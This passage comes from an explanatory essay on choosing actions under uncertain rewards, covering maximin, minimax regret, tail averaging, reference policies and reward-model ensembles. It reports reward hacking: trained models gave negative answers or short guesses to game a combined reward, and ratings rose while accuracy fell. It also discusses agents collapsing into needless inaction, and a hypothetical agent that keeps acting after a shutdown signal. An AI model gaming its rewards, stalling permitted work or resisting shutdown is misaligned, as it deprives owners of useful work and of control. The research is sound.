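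The theorem and the experiments also assume that the reward is correct even in the rare levels where the two goals differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that designers may get the reward wrong in those levels, as in Lavaland. If the designers didn't consider what the mouse should do when the cheese is outside the corner, the training reward may favour the corner there too, and the adversary will then measure regret by the wrong goal. They suggest treating the true goal as uncertain in such levels, which would combine the two kinds of uncertainty, but leave this to future work.

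Regret was still difficult to measure in 2026. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by learnability instead, while *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* aims at better estimates of regret. Both concern uncertain environments, so they don't show how an agent should handle several reward hypotheses.

### From small grids to large models

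Regan and Boutilier's largest problem had 90 situations, and Lavaland's reward functions were weighted sums of at most 50 features. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained each of their agents on a single graphics processor in under two hours. These experiments don't show how maximin and minimax regret would work in a large language model that considers many detailed hypotheses about what its user wants.

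Measuring regret would be harder for such a model. It would need to know how good the best available plan is under each hypothesis. A program can find the shortest route to a piece of cheese, but none can find the best way to reorganise a company's files. If the model compared its plans with the best alternative it could think of, it would tend to underestimate its regret on the tasks it was worst at, as happened in Keys and Chests.

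An admitted set that is too small or too large could cause trouble. A small sample of hypotheses may leave out the one that would have protected the owner, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into even in a grid with four types of terrain. With a very large set, every plan is more likely to score badly under some hypothesis. Lavaland doesn't show how often a realistic set would stop a maximin agent altogether, because the robot could usually go round the lava.

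Experiments have also done little to test the choice of unit. The maze experiments used one reward function, and Regan and Boutilier drew all their random rewards from one interval. Minimax regret therefore did well in settings where its main weakness, the lack of a common unit, could not appear. A language model comparing "the owner wants a tidy drive" with "the owner wants a full record" would have no such interval.

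Marklund and colleagues distinguish falling short from doing harm, so a useful experiment would also need to record more than regret or the number of disasters. In the shared drive example, the experimenter would have to record how often the agent stopped, what the owner lost from each delay, and whether the plans it rejected would have left the owner worse off than having no agent.

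## Rules that keep the worst case but avoid the collapse

Maximin can rank every option equally or lead the agent to do nothing, and minimax regret sometimes does the same. To get an agent that acts but keeps some protection against bad cases, a designer can change which candidate reward functions the agent considers, the baseline it measures value from, how much weight it gives the worst case, or how it breaks ties. Most of these changes weaken a guarantee.

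### Admitting only hypotheses that fit a demonstration

The most direct remedy is a smaller admitted set. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, let the agent observe an expert and admit only the reward functions under which the expert did nearly as well as possible. Write r(π) for the value of policy π under r, and E for the expert's policy. The agent chooses

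max over π of min over r in R of r(π)

where R contains every r such that r(E) ≥ r(π) − ε for every policy π

The demonstration rules out every hypothesis under which the expert's regret exceeds ε. Under each remaining hypothesis, copying the expert is at most ε worse than doing nothing, so the agent has an alternative to inaction. The condition also prevents most hypotheses v from being admitted together with their opposites −v, because the expert can be within ε of the best policy under both only if the values of the best and worst policies under v differ by at most 2ε.

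An agent can't learn the value of something from a demonstration if the expert never encountered it. In one test, the expert crossed a small grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then crossed a larger grid that also contained a fifth type. In 100 runs, the agent never entered the unfamiliar terrain and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. It had a strong reason to move, since the reward for reaching the target was 10 and the penalty for entering a familiar square was at most 0.5. Huang and colleagues also used only maps on which the agent could reach the target under every reward function consistent with the demonstration. If unfamiliar terrain had surrounded the target, it might have stopped the agent.

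More demonstrations can make the agent less cautious. In another test, the agent balanced a pole on a cart that moved along a track with a blue zone and a yellow zone of unknown value. After observing an expert who had encountered only the blue zone and avoided it, the agent avoided both zones. When it also had a demonstration from a track with the yellow zone, it used the yellow zone.

The drawback is that the owner now depends on the expert's competence. If the expert's behaviour was worse than the best by more than ε under the true reward function, the agent discards that function.

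Demonstrations also can't rule out a hypothesis under which every option is equally disastrous. Under r3, the confidentiality hypothesis, every option on the shared drive has zero regret, so r3 is consistent with anything the owner might do there. Maximin on the original values would therefore still tie the three options.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Huang and colleagues give an example with two routes. The expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one hypothesis and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. If ε is 25, both hypotheses fit the demonstration, and maximin picks the bottom route because its lowest value is higher. But the bottom route is worth 10 less than the top route under the first hypothesis, so an agent that maximizes its worst-case gain over the expert's policy stays on the top route.

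An agent that learns from human preferences needs a reference point for reward. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people compare pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of behaviour. The probability that someone prefers one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' rewards, so the comparisons can't show whether a constant has been added to every trajectory's reward. If the agent treated every such constant as possible, each policy's worst value would be minus infinity and all policies would tie.

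Zhan and colleagues admit the reward functions that explain the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one does. They then subtract the average reward of a reference distribution of trajectories, μ:

max over π of min over r in R of [r(π) − r(μ)]

The added constant cancels, leaving the worst-case gain described earlier, with μ as the baseline instead of doing nothing. An agent that can reproduce μ therefore departs from it only for a policy that is better under every candidate reward function. If the candidates disagree about every change from μ, the agent still collapses, but into behaving like μ.

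This can be much more useful than shutting down. If μ describes how a competent person answers questions, an uncertain agent still answers questions. The agent can also improve on the reference where the evidence is clear. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an agent that imitates its demonstrator where it is unsure which situations are good, and outperforms the demonstrator where it is confident.

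The designer gives up any absolute limit on how bad the outcome can be, since the reference policy may itself do harm.

Language-model training often has a reference policy built in. The standard objective rewards good answers and subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp(reward/β)

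If the worst-case reward is the same for every answer, so is the exponential, and the model doesn't change. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines this penalty with the lowest reward across several models. For each prompt, it also sets the average reward of the policy that produced the training data to zero, which is another reference point.

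### Language models trained on several reward models

A reward model is a program that learns to score answers from human comparisons. A designer can train several, use them as a small set of candidate reward functions, and score each answer by the lowest rating it receives. This is meant to prevent *overoptimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

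Early results from scoring answers by the minimum across several reward models were encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, using a larger model in place of human judges. When they generated up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest minimum score, they saw no overoptimisation, even with a quarter of the training labels wrong. Averaging the five scores did lead to overoptimisation when labels were wrong. When they trained the language model itself on the minimum score, overoptimisation fell, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the initial model eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably hurt performance.

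Taking the minimum score across several reward models works as long as at least one of them doesn't overrate a bad answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this condition often fails because all the reward models make similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither eliminated the problem.

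Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect such shared mistakes from the scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by 3 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 3 points better. They also compared ways of combining five judges' scores to choose among 32 answers to each school maths problem. Choosing by the minimum score gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the average and 7.5% for the best single judge. With only 120 test problems and a weak model writing the answers, none of the rules was clearly better than the average.

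Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the average rating of four evaluators improved at first, but with longer training its accuracy fell while its ratings kept rising.

Training on a minimum can also collapse in the way the theory predicts. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on maths problems with two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The first reward was for a correct answer. The second was for a short response in one experiment and for a negative final answer in the other. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved within four attempts.

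| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, short | Qwen3-1.7B, negative | Qwen3-4B, short | Qwen3-4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Correctness only | 48% | 48% | 63% | 63% |
| Minimum of the two | 14% | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| Extra reward only if correct | 45% | 49% | 58% | 63% |

Only about 5% of the problems have a negative number as the right answer. On the rest, no answer can satisfy both rewards, so the minimum reward is zero for every answer. The training method compares answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers score zero. The smaller model stalled, while the larger one began giving negative answers to most problems.

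In the experiment with short responses, a long correct solution scored zero, just like a wrong answer, while a lucky short guess scored 1. Both models ended up guessing, in responses of about nine tokens (word fragments).

Li and colleagues' remedy, in the last row, counts the extra reward only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer scores 0, a correct answer that doesn't satisfy the extra reward scores 1/2, and one that satisfies both rewards scores 1. This restores the differences that the minimum erased, but the designer has to decide which reward to trust. Li and colleagues choose the one that changes the model least when used alone. The remedy doesn't carry over directly to an admitted set of reward hypotheses, because at most one of those is true, while the two rewards in these experiments are separate goals that both matter.

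### Averaging over the worst cases

If the designer can assign probabilities to the hypotheses, the agent can use a *percentile criterion*, which ignores a fixed share of the worst cases and judges each option by the lowest value that remains. Regan and Boutilier describe a version by Delage and Mannor as somewhat less pessimistic than maximin, but note that it gives no bound on performance. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, also object that finding the best policy by this criterion is computationally intractable in general, and that the criterion ignores how bad the excluded cases are.

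They use *conditional value at risk* instead, which is the average over the worst cases. If t is the share of cases to average and X is the value of an option, then

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / t]

This formula also works when the boundary falls inside one hypothesis, in which case only part of that hypothesis's probability counts.

Suppose the agent on the shared drive gives r1 (tidiness) a probability of 60%, r2 (a full record) 35% and r3 (confidentiality) 5%. Plan A's worst 10% then consists of 5% at −100 and 5% at −4, so its average is −52.

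| Share of worst cases averaged | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −100 | −100 | −100 | Tie |
| 10% | −50 | −52 | −50.5 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −10 | −10.8 | −9.9 | Plan B |
| 100% | −5 | −0.4 | −2.95 | Plan A |

Averaging over more than the worst 5% of cases breaks the tie, but at first the agent still chooses inaction. Plan B wins once the share passes about 49%, and plan A once it passes 57.5%. Averaging over half of all cases gives little protection against rare disasters, so here the tail average prevents inaction only by removing most of the agent's caution.

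The percentile criterion selects doing nothing if it excludes the worst 10%, and plan A if it excludes the worst 45%. Both cutoffs exclude r3 completely, so the choice would stay the same even if plan A were worth minus a million under r3.

Brown and colleagues also let the designer mix the tail average with the ordinary average:

λ · E[X] + (1 − λ) · CVaR

If the tail is the worst 10%, the agent on the drive does nothing when λ is below about 0.20, follows plan B when λ is between about 0.20 and 0.37, and follows plan A when λ is higher.

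In one test, the agent decides when to replace parts in an ageing machine. Leaving the machine alone is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. An agent that considers only the average never replaces anything, while one that considers only the worst 1% of cases always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes does so earlier. The cautious agent acts in this problem because doing nothing is the risky choice.

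Their method can score a policy by its value or by its gain over a demonstrator, which they call *baseline regret*. They compared the two versions on a grid of red and white squares with unknown penalties, using a demonstration that stayed on white squares. With λ at zero, the version based on value took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might also carry high penalties and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. The version based on gains avoided all red squares. The choice of reference point therefore still matters when the rule averages the worst cases instead of using only the single worst. In the drive example, averaging the worst regrets relative to the best option picks plan A for every tail size.

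Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the average and the minimum with a single formula. Write p(r) for the probability of r. The score of option a is

−β log Σᵣ p(r) exp(−r(a)/β)

A large β gives the ordinary average and a β close to zero gives the minimum. The rule can be interpreted as an imaginary opponent shifting probability towards the bad hypotheses, with β setting the penalty for doing so. The pure minimum discards all the other information the reward models provide.

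In the shared drive example, r3 adds the same term to the sum for every option, so it can't affect the ranking, however low the value it assigns. With the probabilities above, the agent picks plan A when β is 10, plan B when β is 2, and doing nothing when β is 0.5. But the exponential magnifies small differences between very bad values, so the soft minimum handles exact ties much better than near ties. If plan B scored −99.9 under r3 instead of −100, it would win even when β is 10.

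All of these rules give up the guarantee that holds under every admitted hypothesis. They protect the owner against a hypothesis only in proportion to its probability, or not at all. They also need probabilities, which a set of admitted hypotheses doesn't supply by itself.

### Adding a small task objective

A designer who doesn't want to give every hypothesis a probability can single out one goal, u, and add a small multiple of it to the worst case. One proposal does this to the low-impact design in which shutting down has an expected value of zero under every hypothesis in V:

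max over π of [ε · E[u(X)] + min over v in V of E[v(X)]]

The expectations depend on the policy and on what the agent knows. In the drive example, if gains are measured from doing nothing and u is tidiness, doing nothing scores 0, plan A scores 10ε − 4 and plan B scores 4ε − 1. The agent does nothing if ε is below 1/4, follows plan B if ε is between 1/4 and 1/2, and follows plan A if ε is above 1/2. With the original values, where all three options tie at −100, the agent follows plan A for any positive ε.

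The agent can now accept an expected loss under some hypotheses, but the loss is limited. Because the agent can always shut down instead, it accepts a negative worst case only if ε times the gain in u makes up for it. If u can vary by at most 10 points and ε is 0.3, the agent's expected loss is at most 3 points under any admitted hypothesis.

One hope for the proposal was that the agent would also respond to a shutdown button. If people are less likely to press the button when u is the right goal, pressing it is evidence against u, and the agent should pursue u less. But it may not stop, because it may already have lowered some of the other values while pursuing u, and its best next move may be to raise the lowest of them. On the drive, an agent that has deleted the drafts and then learns that tidiness was the wrong goal might start recovering every file anyone ever deleted, just when the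 owner wants it to leave the drive alone. The limit on expected losses is reassuring only if the agent calculates those losses correctly.

### Comparing the next-worst case

An agent using maximin can also break ties without weakening the worst-case guarantee. It lists each option's values from worst to best and compares the lowest. If those are equal, it compares the second-lowest, and so on. Beukman and colleagues' refinement of minimax regret applies a similar idea to training levels.

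In the hospital's shared-disaster case, operating has the values −100 and 10, and not operating has −100 and 0. The lowest values tie, so the rule compares the next lowest and picks operating. It never picks an option if another is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one.

On the shared drive, the lists are (−100, 0, 0) for doing nothing, (−100, −4, 10) for plan A, and (−100, −1, 4) for plan B. The leak gives all three the same lowest value, so r2 decides, and the agent does nothing instead of being indifferent. With separate disasters, both lists are (−100, 0), so the options remain tied. The rule also helps only when the lowest values are exactly equal, and it still needs a common scale to compare values from different hypotheses.

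When a rule gives no answer, the agent can ask a person, as the agents with mentors do. A good question distinguishes between hypotheses that favour different options. On the drive, the agent should ask whether the owner cares more about tidiness or a full record, rather than about the old leak. The designer also has to let a clear answer remove a hypothesis from the admitted set, or a maximin agent may ignore the answer.
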